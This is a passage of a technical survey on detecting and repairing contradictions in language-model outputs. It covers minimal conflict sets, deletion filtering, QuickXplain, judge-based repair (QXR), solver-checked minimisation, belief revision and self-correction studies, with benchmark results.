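In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no such list. They take a finished conversation in which the model failed a task it could do from a single message. They replace one of the model's turns with the word "Acknowledged", replay the user's later messages, and let the model write new replies. Then they restore that turn and try the next one. In 63.7% of 237 failed conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the result. Most replacements made no difference, which suggests that deleting the whole history would discard many harmless turns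 along with a few harmful ones.

This approach takes a lot of compute because each replacement requires running the rest of the conversation again, and it needs a way to score the final answer. It also finds the turns that affected the outcome, which may not be the ones that contain false claims. It can flag a true statement that distracted the model from the user's request and miss a false one that had no effect on the final answer.

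## Isolating the smallest set of claims that cannot all be true

Someone fixing a contradiction in a report of 200 claims needs a short list of claims that can't all be true, containing only those involved in the contradiction. Methods for producing such lists come from fault diagnosis and constraint solving, where engineers use them to explain why a set of requirements has no solution. The methods need only a solver or a judge that can check whether a set of claims is consistent.

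### Conflicts and the ways to break them

*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2021) formally defines two kinds of set. Let F be all the claims in a text, and let F \ R be the claims left after removing R.

- M is a minimal inconsistent set of F, or a conflict for short, if M is inconsistent and every smaller selection from M is consistent.
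- R is a minimal correction set of F if F \ R is consistent, and removing only some of the claims in R would leave the text inconsistent.

The train example from the first section has both kinds. Its claims are that the train arrives at 8 or 9 (A), does not arrive at 8 (B), does not arrive at 9 (C), and arrives at 8 (D).

| Minimal inconsistent sets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
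| B, D | A, D |
| | C, D |

Removing B alone makes the text consistent. So does removing A and D together, or C and D together.

Each column can be derived from the other using hitting sets, which are sets that share at least one member with every set in a collection. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and the conflicts are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets. B belongs to both conflicts, so B alone is a correction set. Conversely, any set that hits all three correction sets must contain B, plus either D or both A and C, so the minimal hitting sets are the two conflicts, {B, D} and {A, B, C}.

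A repair must remove at least one claim from every conflict, because any conflict left intact keeps the text inconsistent. Doing so is also enough to make the text consistent, because every inconsistent set of claims contains a conflict.

A conflict or correction set is minimal if no member can be dropped from it, even if another set has fewer members. Removing A and D is a minimal correction even though removing B alone would also restore consistency. Most programs that claim to find a minimal set find one in this sense, because finding the set with the fewest members is much harder. A solver that checks consistency looks for one situation in which all the claims are true. To determine whether a conflict of at most five claims exists, a program must check whether there is a selection of five that cannot all be true in any situation.

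Gamba and colleagues find the smallest conflict by using hitting sets. On the train claims, their method could run as follows:

1. The program knows no correction sets yet, so it starts with no claims and adds as many as it can without creating a contradiction. It reaches A, C and D. The claim left over, B, is a correction set.
2. The smallest set that hits this correction set is B alone, which is consistent. The program can add C but then neither A nor D, so A and D are another correction set.
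3. A and B hit both correction sets. They are consistent, and the program can add neither C nor D to them, so C and D are a third correction set.
4. The smallest set that hits all three is B and D. It is inconsistent, so it is the answer.

Every inconsistent set must include at least one claim from each correction set. No set smaller than the one in step 4 includes a claim from all three, so no smaller set can be inconsistent. The researchers use this method to explain logic puzzles one step at a time, and they can weight each clue so that the program prioritizes explanations that are easy to follow.

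### Removing one claim at a time

The simplest way to find a conflict with no removable member is deletion filtering. Take a report with these eight claims:

1. The meeting is in Leeds.
2. The audit is on Thursday.
3. An outside firm is carrying out the audit.
4. The finance director is chairing the meeting.
5. The meeting is after the audit.
6. The audit covers travel expenses.
7. The meeting is on Wednesday of the same week as the audit.
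8. The minutes go to the board.

Suppose an answer makes eight claims, and claims 2, 5 and 7 can't all be true, although any two of them can. The program has found only that the eight claims together are inconsistent. To isolate the three, it leaves out one claim at a time and checks the remaining ones. If they are still inconsistent, it discards the omitted claim for good. Otherwise, it puts the claim back.

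| Check | Claim left out | Remaining claims | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Inconsistent | Discard 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Consistent | Keep 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Inconsistent | Discard 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Inconsistent | Discard 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2, 6, 7, 8 | Consistent | Keep 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2, 5, 7, 8 | Inconsistent | Discard 6 |
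| 7 | 7 | 2, 5, 8 | Consistent | Keep 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 2, 5, 7 | Inconsistent | Discard 8 |

The program never has to recheck the claims it kept. For example, it put claim 5 back because claims 2, 6, 7 and 8 are consistent without it. Removing claim 5 from the final set leaves only claims 2 and 7, which are among those four, so they must be consistent too.

Deletion filtering also removes the unnecessary claims from an unsatisfiable core that a solver returns. If the core has 12 claims out of 1,000, the program can ignore the other 988 and reach a minimal set with 12 more checks.

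### Splitting the claims in half

Checking claims one by one is slow when there are hundreds of them and only a few clash. Repeatedly halving the list and keeping the half that contains the contradiction would be faster, but it fails when the clashing claims are in different halves, as in the meeting example. Claims 1 to 4 are consistent because the date of the audit is the only clashing claim among them. Claims 5 to 8 are consistent because, without that date, the audit could be on Monday.

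The QuickXplain algorithm, introduced in *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004), solves this by keeping one half of the claims in place as background while it searches the other. The table follows the version in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020). The program has already confirmed that the eight claims together are inconsistent.

| Check | Claims in the check | Result | What follows |
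|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Consistent | The conflict includes something from 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Consistent | It includes something from 7 and 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Inconsistent | Keep 7, discard 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | Consistent | It includes something from 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | Inconsistent | Keep 5, discard 6 |
| 6 | 5, 7 | Consistent | It includes something from 1 to 4 |
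| 7 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | Inconsistent | Discard 3 and 4 |
| 8 | 1, 5, 7 | Consistent | Keep 2 |
| 9 | 2, 5, 7 | Inconsistent | Discard 1 |

The first five checks search the second half of the list with claims 1 to 4 as background and find claims 5 and 7. The other four search the first half with claims 5 and 7 as background and find claim 2.

Rodler reports that even professors of computer science find it hard to see why this produces a minimal set, and that the original paper gave no proof. The main step of his own proof is a short argument that no claim can be dropped from the set. Claim 2 has to stay because claims 5 and 7 were consistent without it in check 6. If claim 5 could be dropped, claims 2 and 7 would be inconsistent on their own. Claims 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 would then be inconsistent too, because adding claims never restores consistency, but those five were consistent in check 4. The same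 argument, using check 2, rules out dropping claim 7.

When a text contains several conflicts, the order of the claims determines which one the program finds. In an example from Rodler, claims 3, 4 and 7 form one conflict and claims 4, 5 and 8 another. QuickXplain returns 3, 4 and 7. Deletion filtering, working upwards from claim 1, would discard claim 3 and return 4, 5 and 8. Junker uses this effect by letting users rank the constraints, so that an explanation contains the ones they consider most important. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) mentions a 2015 extension that finds several conflicts in one pass.

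### How many checks each method needs

On eight claims, deletion filtering took eight checks and QuickXplain took nine, so the cleverer method was slightly worse. The advantage of splitting appears with longer lists. According to *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011), which uses QuickXplain to find faulty statements in formal knowledge bases, isolating a conflict of k claims among s takes at most

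2k × (log₂(s/k) + 1)

checks, and in the best case about log₂(s/k) + 2k. Deletion filtering always takes s checks. The table applies these formulas to a list of 1,000 claims.

| Claims in the conflict | Deletion filtering | QuickXplain, best case | QuickXplain, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 13 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 153 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 253 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 2,000 |

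For a two-claim conflict, QuickXplain needs 13 to 40 checks instead of 1,000. The gain shrinks as the conflict grows, and QuickXplain can be slower than deletion filtering once the conflict includes more than an eighth of the list.

No method could do much better on small conflicts. A list of 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs, and each check has two possible answers, so 18 checks can distinguish at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possibilities. A method that always finds the conflicting pair must therefore sometimes use at least 19 checks. He and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of checks needed in the worst case is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible conflicts of size k, rounded up.

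### Why comparing pairs cannot replace these methods

As mentioned in the first section, He and colleagues proved that comparing every pair of claims can miss a contradiction. Their proof is essentially a scheduling problem.

Suppose a conference has four talks and only three time slots. A report contains six claims, one for each pair of talks, that the two talks are in different slots. Any two of these claims can be true together, because two slots are enough to keep both pairs apart. But all six together would require four slots, and there are only three. The same construction works for any N ≥ 3 talks, with N − 1 slots and N(N−1)/2 claims.

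The example is harder for small checks than the theorem requires. Removing any one of the six claims allows the two talks in that claim to share a slot, so the other five claims are consistent. A program that compared five or fewer claims at a time would therefore miss the contradiction. With ten talks and nine slots, the conflict would involve 45 claims, and any 44 of them would be consistent.

Ordinary reports seldom contain anything like this, but they do contain small versions, such as the meeting and the audit. A later section covers parity chains, another kind of conflict that involves every claim in the set.

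### Using a judge in place of a solver

A solver can run QuickXplain only on formulas. For ordinary sentences, He and colleagues propose QXR, short for Query-eXplain-and-Repair, which uses a judge as the checker. The judge sees a list of statements and replies with one word, "consistent" or "inconsistent". The procedure is a loop:

1. Ask the judge whether all the claims are consistent, and stop if they are.
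2. If they aren't, run QuickXplain with the judge as the checker to isolate a conflict.
3. Delete enough claims to break every conflict found in this round.
4. Go back to step 1 with the claims that remain.

Developers can also divide the claims into groups, for example one for each person or event in a report. QXR then looks for one conflict in each inconsistent group before it deletes anything.

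Step 3 requires a hitting set, and finding the smallest one can take too long when there are many conflicts. QXR therefore uses a greedy method, which repeatedly deletes the claim that appears in the most remaining conflicts. With the two train conflicts, it would delete B, which resolves both. For m conflicts, it deletes at most 1 + ln m times as many claims as necessary, which is about 3.3 times as many for ten conflicts.

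The number of judge calls needed to isolate one conflict of k claims among N grows no faster than k log N. The whole procedure multiplies this by the number of rounds and the number of groups. For 28 claims with four conflicts of two claims each, the worst-case formula for QuickXplain gives about 20 calls per round, including the check of the whole set, or about 80 in all. The version of QuickXplain printed with QXR may take more, because it can make two checks at steps where Rodler's version makes one. Asking a model to fix the whole list takes a single call.

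The final set is certain to be consistent if the judge is perfect, but with a real judge, He and colleagues can guarantee only that QXR has broken every conflict it isolated.

In their experiments, the researchers put all the claims in one group. QXR then isolates only one conflict per round, which gives the greedy method no basis for choosing between the claims in it, because each appears in exactly one conflict. A fixed tie-breaking rule therefore decides which claim to delete. This can remove more claims than necessary. If QXR found the conflict between B and D first and deleted D, then A, B and C would still be inconsistent, and it would have to delete a second claim. Deleting B would have resolved both conflicts. Collecting several conflicts before deleting anything would avoid some unnecessary deletions but require more calls to the judge.

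### What QXR keeps and what it misses

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of claims built from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER. VitaminC comes from Wikipedia revisions, in which a small edit can make a true sentence false. Each VitaminC set had 24 to 32 claims, with two to six planted contradictions between pairs of claims. The FEVER sets had 20 to 62 claims. They combined supported claims with refuted ones and the evidence against them, so one claim could belong to several conflicts.

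The alternative was direct judging, in which the same model sees the whole list once and returns the claims it judges consistent. Precision and recall are again calculated on the claims a method keeps, so low recall means it removed too many claims that it should have kept. Each cell lists the score for direct judging first, then the score for QXR.

| Judge | Recall on VitaminC | F1 on VitaminC | F1 on FEVER |
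|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.854 → 0.975 | 0.912 → 0.965 | 0.889 → 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.877 → 0.983 | 0.915 → 0.960 | 0.907 → 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 → 0.957 | 0.762 → 0.966 | 0.944 → 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 → 0.968 | 0.611 → 0.976 | 0.989 → 0.964 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 → 0.990 | 0.837 → 0.981 | 0.897 → 0.983 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.926 → 0.995 | 0.954 → 0.975 | 0.976 → 0.985 |
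| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 → 0.978 | 0.739 → 0.972 | 0.865 → 0.976 |

The main weakness of direct judging was that it deleted too many claims. An average VitaminC set had 28 claims, of which a perfect repair would delete four. Sonnet 4.5 also deleted about nine good claims per set when judging directly, compared with about one when using QXR.

As a baseline, a program that returned every VitaminC set unchanged would have perfect recall, a precision of about 0.86 and an F1 of about 0.92. Six of the seven models had a lower F1 when they judged directly. On FEVER, the same program would have an F1 of about 0.94, and four of the seven models scored lower. QXR beat this baseline with every judge on both collections.

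The largest improvement in the table may overstate QXR's advantage. Opus 4.6's recall on VitaminC rose from 0.574 to 0.968, but its precision when judging directly was only 0.654, while every other judge had at least 0.955. Over-pruning can't easily explain such low precision, since keeping every claim would give 0.86. Some of its answers must have contained very few of the right claims. One explanation that fits the numbers is that about a third of its answers were unusable, for example because they were in the wrong format, and scored zero. The rest would then have had a precision of about 0.98 and a recall of about 0.86, much like the other judges. QXR would still have done better, but by much less.

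The wording of the direct prompt may also have contributed to over-pruning. He and colleagues describe the task as returning the largest consistent set, but the basic prompt they publish asks only for mutually consistent facts. A model that dropped both members of every contradictory pair would have followed that instruction. Better prompts didn't solve the problem. One told the model to work step by step and decide which fact to keep from each contradiction. On a smaller sample of VitaminC, recall with this prompt ranged from 0.57 for Mistral Large 2 to 0.91 for Sonnet 4, lower than QXR achieved with the same models on the full collection.

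QXR's weakness is that it stops as soon as the judge answers "consistent", so any contradiction the judge misses stays in the text. Precision understates this problem because most claims in each set were fine to begin with. Sonnet 4's precision with QXR on VitaminC was 0.938, yet about one and a half contradictions remained in each set, out of an average of four. The best judge on this measure, Opus 4.6, left about one contradiction for every three sets. Sonnet 4.5 left almost none when it judged directly, because it deleted so much. Someone preparing a safety document might accept losing good claims to remove the contradictions, but someone summarising research probably wouldn't.

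Direct judging sometimes beat QXR. Opus 4.6 scored 0.989 on FEVER with one call per set, and 0.964 with QXR, which makes many calls. The third test used RAMDocs, a collection of search results that give conflicting answers to the same question, split into 30 claims per example. QXR improved the F1 of four of the five models, including Qwen2.5 32B, which rose from 0.845 to 0.920. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.882 to 0.870 because its precision dropped from 0.962 to 0.887, although its recall rose. He and colleagues conclude that QXR is worth the extra calls mainly when most of a set is sound and losing good claims would be a serious problem.

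The results on VitaminC are weak evidence of how well the method finds large conflicts. All the planted contradictions were pairs, so a program that compared the claims two at a time could in principle have found every one, with 378 comparisons for an average set. He and colleagues didn't run such a program, arguing that it takes too much computation and can't find larger conflicts. Their strongest results therefore come from a setting where QuickXplain's ability to find conflicts of three or more claims made no difference.

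The scores also do not show that QXR deletes the false claim. The researchers accept any repair that removes the minimum number of claims, so deleting the true claim in a contradictory pair scores the same as deleting the false one. The next section covers how to choose which claim to give up.

### Letting a model propose and a solver check

A judge's mistakes matter less if a solver checks the result. *Large Language Models for Safe Minimization* (Yadavally, Rong and colleagues) presents SAFEMIN, in which a language model guesses which constraints clash and a solver accepts or rejects the guess. The constraints are already formulas, so they don't need to be translated from English.

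One example has 37 constraints on a piece of text. Four of them cannot all hold: characters 1 and 5 are the same, characters 5 and 6 are the same, characters 1 and 3 are the same, and characters 3 and 6 are different. Most of the others concern the text's length, which is irrelevant to this conflict. A person can see that at a glance and ignore them, and SAFEMIN relies on the model to do the same.

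The model reads the whole list of constraints and proposes a smaller set that should still be inconsistent. It does this five times to get different suggestions. A small program replaces any constraint the model miscopied with the most similar one in the original list. The solver then tests each suggestion, discards any that are consistent, and reduces the rest to minimal sets.

The solver's check is necessary because models sometimes present a consistent set as inconsistent. When they gave only one suggestion, GPT-3.5 made this mistake in 52.6% of cases, GPT-4 in 18.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 12.4%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

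With five suggestions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced at least one valid set for 94.3% of 388 inconsistent lists, only slightly more than the 92.3% for a simple search that deleted one or two constraints at a time. But Claude cut the lists by 83% on average, while the simple search cut them by about 6% when it succeeded. In 244 of the 388 cases, Claude's suggestion was already minimal.

Yadavally and colleagues found that Claude removed 98% of the constraints that it could safely remove. They describe its suggestions as only about 2% larger than minimal sets, but that doesn't follow. If a list of 45 constraints contains a conflict of three, removing 98% of the other 42 leaves about four constraints, a third more than necessary. That is still a very good starting point for the solver.

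SAFEMIN can also find several conflicts in one list, because different suggestions may lead to different conflicts. It found 523 across the test, 42.9% more than the 366 the solver found by running once on each full list. But SAFEMIN had five attempts, and the solver found 887 when the researchers also ran it five times, with different random settings. SAFEMIN still found 138 conflicts that those runs missed, so the two approaches complement each other.

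The same division of labour could work on a model's report. One model would suggest a few claims that seem to conflict, and deletion filtering would use a few more checks to remove any that the contradiction doesn't depend on. But the checker would again be a judge unless someone first translated the claims from ordinary sentences into formulas. SAFEMIN's guarantee comes from the solver, and Yadavally and colleagues tested SAFEMIN only on formulas about text strings.

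### Measuring how inconsistent a text is

Two reports can both contain contradictions, but one can be much more inconsistent than the other. Logicians have proposed many ways to measure this difference. Weinzierl and Corea (2025), in *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement*, use two of them. One counts the conflicts. The other counts the basic statements, called atoms, that appear in formulas belonging to at least one conflict.

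One of their examples is the set a, ¬a, a → b, ¬b ∧ c, where the arrow means "if a, then b". It has two conflicts. The first is between a and ¬a, and the second is among a, a → b, and ¬b ∧ c, since a and a → b imply b. The set scores 2 on the first measure. It scores 3 on the second because all four formulas belong to a conflict and they mention a, b and c. The second measure counts c because it shares a formula with ¬b, even though c plays no part in either conflict.

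Both measures are hard to compute, partly because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Weinzierl and Corea generated random sets of at most 15 formulas, and the worst set had 51 conflicts. They trained models to predict the scores without finding the conflicts, and report that the predictions are useful approximations in many settings. A prediction could help someone decide which of several thousand files to examine first, but it wouldn't identify the claims that clash.

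The number of conflicts is also a poor guide to how much work a text needs. If a report gives the wrong opening date for a bridge and ten other claims each contradict that date, the report has ten conflicts, but correcting the date removes them all. A report with ten unrelated conflicts needs ten corrections. The size of the smallest correction set is a better estimate, since it is 1 for the first report and 10 for the second.

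## Asking the model to resolve the contradiction

A minimal inconsistent set shows which claims conflict, but not which one is false. The model that wrote the claims may be able to identify the false one, so the usual next step is to send the set back and ask for a correction. The wording of the request matters because a model can restore consistency not only by correcting the false claim, but also by changing a true one or making the passage too vague to contradict anything.

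### What the request should contain

In the bridge report from earlier, page 2 gives 1974 as the year the bridge closed for repairs, and page 30 says that traffic crossed it every day until 1980. A good request quotes the clashing claims word for word, states that they can't all be true, and lists the replies the model may give:

> Your report makes these two claims: "The bridge closed for repairs in 1974" and "Traffic crossed the bridge every day from its opening until 1980." They cannot both be true as written. Withdraw one or both, qualify one, or explain how both can be true. Give your evidence, and do not change a claim you still think is correct.

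| Reply | Example | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | The bridge did not close in 1974. | Whether other claims in the report depend on the closure |
| Qualify | Traffic crossed it every day until 1980, except during the repairs. | Whether any source supports the exception |
| Show that both can be true | The bridge closed only at night, so traffic still crossed every day. | Whether the model invented the night closures |

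Quoting the output exactly stops the checker from adding its own errors. The request should include the original sentences alongside any rewritten ones, just as it would for a human reviewer. It should also include any background fact the checker relied on, such as that a closed bridge carries no traffic.

The request should include all the conflicting claims without singling one out as wrong, because some checkers always flag the later of two conflicting steps, even when the earlier one is false. When a contradiction depends on three or more claims, leaving one out hides it. A model shown only two of the three claims about the meeting and the audit could correctly reply that they agree.

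The prompt should let the model withdraw more than one claim, because more than one may be false, as in most of the ChatGPT pairs that Mündler and colleagues checked. It should also let the model defend all the claims, because the checker may have flagged a contradiction that doesn't exist.

After the model replies, the program should check the entire text again. A new claim about night closures, for example, might agree with page 30 but contradict page 12.

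### Choosing which claim to give up

Logicians call this problem belief revision. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists its three operations. Expansion only adds a claim, contraction only removes one, and revision adds a claim and removes others to avoid contradiction.

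AGM treats a set of beliefs as including everything that follows from them, so contraction takes more than deleting a sentence. If a report drops "the bridge closed in 1974" but keeps "the bridge closed twelve years after it opened in 1962", the model hasn't withdrawn the closing date, because it still follows from the sentence that remains.

The guiding idea is minimal change, which *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes as modifying the belief set as little as possible in response to new information. This rules out deleting a whole page to fix one date, but it often leaves several options. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, give an example with five statements:

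- John was born in Portugal.
- Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
- John and Pedro are compatriots.
- Massaguassú is not a country.
- Massaguassú is in Brazil.

The five statements are inconsistent if people are citizens only of the country they were born in. The fourth statement plays no part in the conflict, and removing any one of the other four resolves it. These four repairs are equally small, so preferring the smallest change doesn't determine which statement to remove. All five statements could also be true if John was born in Portugal and holds Brazilian citizenship, in which case the unstated assumption about birthplace was the mistake. A request that allowed only deletions would rule out this solution.

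AGM breaks ties by assuming an order of preference among beliefs, so that the least firmly held one is discarded first. Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on where that order comes from. They add that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so practical systems use approximations.

*BeliefBank* (2021), an early system for language models, stored a model's answers alongside rules connecting them and used the solver Z3 to decide which answers to reverse. Reversing an answer carried a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule carried a penalty too. Z3 searched for the combination of answers with the lowest total penalty, a problem called weighted MaxSAT.

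Suppose a model answers with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, and with confidence 0.6 that a poodle is not an animal. Breaking the rule that every dog is an animal carries a penalty of 1.

| Choice | Penalty | Penalty with confidence counted double |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers and break the rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accept that a poodle is an animal | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Decide that a poodle is not a dog | 0.9 | 1.8 |

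The solver makes the right correction in the middle column. In the last column, it leaves the contradiction in place because changing either answer carries a higher penalty than breaking the rule. *BeliefBank* therefore multiplied all the confidences by a number tuned on separate data.

*BeliefBank* needed its rules in advance. ConCoRD, the system in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), used an existing inference model to estimate which answers supported or contradicted each other. It then used those estimates to choose among the base model's possible answers, which improved results on several sets of questions without retraining. Both systems corrected answers after the model had produced them, so the model could repeat the same mistakes.

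Current models can discuss a contradiction in words, but weighting the claims is still a problem. If a model is confidently wrong, weighting by confidence will remove the true claim. A program that deletes as few claims as possible can make a similar error. If a report bases five claims on a false date, the program will keep the date and all five claims, and remove the one correct claim that contradicts them.

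Weighting claims by their sources is often easier to defend. If the closing date comes from the bridge authority's records and the daily traffic claim comes from a tourist leaflet, the difference in sources is a reason to give up the traffic claim, however confidently the model states it.

### A test of repair with a minimal core

*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether showing a model the clashing statements works better than telling it only that something is wrong. The test has 77 problems of seven types, including graph colouring, guest seating and staff scheduling. Fourteen have no solution, and the right response is to report that.

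The model translates the English description of the problem into constraints, and a solver called clingo searches for a solution. If clingo finds none, either the problem is impossible or the model has mistranslated it, for example by adding a requirement that the description doesn't contain. Clingo's output doesn't show which, because its input is only the constraints.

The program then uses deletion filtering, described in the previous section, to find a minimal core among the model's constraints. It never uses the correct answer, so the core can't reveal it. The program gives the core to the model, which may revise its translation up to three times.

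One problem asks for a roster for six workers over five days. Clingo found no solution to the model's first translation, and the core contained seven constraints: the number of staff required on the last day and a limit on how much each of the six workers could work. The model identified that its requirement for the last day was stricter than the one in the description. It relaxed that constraint, and clingo found a valid roster on the next attempt.

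Identifying the seven conflicting constraints didn't show which one was wrong. The model found the error by rereading the problem. A model revising a report from memory has no such outside source to check.

For comparison, Sarkar ran the same procedure with a bare error message that clingo had found no solution. The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google and the stronger of the two models in the study. An answer counts as correct if it is a valid solution or correctly reports that none exists.

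| Method | Correct answers out of 77 | Invented solutions to the 14 impossible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no solver | 57 (74.0%) | 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no solver | 76 (98.7%) | 0 |
| Solver, no repair | 65 (84.4%) | 0 |
| Solver, repair with a bare error message | 68 (88.3%) | 0 |
| Solver, repair with a minimal core | 69 (89.6%) | 0 |

Repair with the core solved one more problem than repair with the bare message, a difference that could easily be chance. The 12 problems that failed without repair were all scheduling problems, which require the model to write constraints that count people and shifts. Repair with the core fixed four of them and broke nothing that already worked.

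The effect was large on DeepSeek-V3.2, the weaker model in this test. It produced invalid solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems (79%) with the bare message and to one (7%) with the core. It produced none when it answered directly, without a solver, so for this model a repair loop with poor feedback was worse than no loop.

In one published example, DeepSeek had to colour four points with three colours so that no two connected points matched. Every point was connected to every other, so this was impossible. When DeepSeek received only the error message, it weakened the rule against matching colours, and clingo then found a solution in which two connected points had the same colour. When DeepSeek received the core, it judged the rule to be correct, left it unchanged and eventually reported that the problem had no solution.

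Sarkar attributes this difference to the core, but the message with the core also included an instruction for the model to leave its constraints unchanged if the problem really was impossible. The bare message didn't. In the colouring example, the core was a single rule covering every pair of connected points, so it can hardly have narrowed the search. The added instruction may explain much of the difference. Testing a third message with that instruction but no core would have separated the two effects.

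Step-by-step reasoning without a solver beat every solver method by at least seven problems. It failed only on a graph with 90 points, which the solver coloured correctly. Unlike step-by-step reasoning, a solver can prove that a set of constraints has no solution, or that a solution is the best possible. But the proof applies only to the constraints the model wrote, as DeepSeek's colouring shows.

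### When the wrong answer contains no contradiction

Asking a model to resolve a contradiction helps only if its mistake has caused one. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured how often mistakes cause contradictions in the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model answered 27.8% of the problems correctly. In 67.1% of its wrong answers, every equation it wrote was true.

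In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4 to get 41, and doubled that to get $82. The correct answer is $18, and nothing in the problem calls for multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. A program that looks for contradictions among these equations will find none, because the arithmetic is right and each step follows from the one before.

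Hegde also built a detector that relied on other signs of error, such as numbers in the question that the model never used. It flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. The model then retried those problems with example solutions chosen to suit the type of error the detector indicated. It corrected 58 of the wrong answers but changed 50 of the 67 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of eight correct answers.

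These figures lead to a rule for deciding when a second attempt is worthwhile. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry corrects, D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils, and π the detector's precision. If the program flags N answers and always keeps the new version, the number of correct answers changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

This is positive only if

π > D / (R + D)

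Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so more than about 86% of the flags had to be correct for retrying to help. The detector's precision was only slightly higher, at 87.6%, so the gain was small. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector would have added only 66 correct answers over 540 retries with the same R.

The model corrected so few answers because the wrong ones usually contained nothing worth keeping. Two-thirds had no false equation, and in another 17% the very first equation was false. At most 16% began correctly and then went wrong at an identifiable step. For the rest, the model had to start over on a problem it had just failed. On a separate set of failures, an accurate diagnosis raised the correction rate slightly, from 15.1% to 18.5%.

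The exact rates are a poor guide to current models, which are far better at school mathematics than Llama 2. But the formula applies to any checker, including one that looks for contradictions. If a model tends to abandon correct claims when questioned, D will be high, and a successful repair will not easily make up for the damage done by a false alarm.

### Correcting answers without outside help

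The simplest form of self-correction is to have a model review its own answer with no new information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on several kinds of task. In one, SAT, the model must choose true or false for each part of a formula so that the whole formula is true. Solvers do the same when they check whether claims are consistent. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice half of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning questions. Each figure is a share of all questions.

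| Model | SAT: wrong to right | SAT: right to wrong | BBEH: wrong to right | BBEH: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.93% |

On SAT, rechecking removed between 46% and 100% of each model's errors and introduced almost no new ones. Checking a solution is easier than finding one because it only requires confirming that each part of the formula holds. On BBEH, some models corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 35% of the questions correctly, then changed well over a third of those answers to wrong ones.

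Checking whether a revised answer is consistent is like checking a solution to a SAT problem. A model can easily confirm that two dates differ, so it should do well at this. Deciding which date is right is more like answering a hard BBEH question a second time.

Stav and colleagues also found that reviewing helped more on types of question where the answer was easier to verify. They didn't compare reviewing with answering from scratch a second time, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from the model finding its mistake.

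Noticing an error and correcting it are separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured both in three older models on 500 mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 26.8% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, presumably because solving the problem again sometimes gave the right answer even when the model hadn't recognised the error. Li tested only wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how many right answers the same prompts would have changed to wrong ones.

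Li then asked each model to identify the step where it had gone wrong and gave it that answer as a hint. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. According to the paper's abstract, hints hurt all the models, but its table shows DeepSeek improving from five to eight corrections out of 30, too few cases to establish an effect either way. The hints came from the models themselves and may often have pointed to the wrong step. A judge that flags the wrong claims as contradictory could do similar harm by directing the model's attention to claims that were fine.

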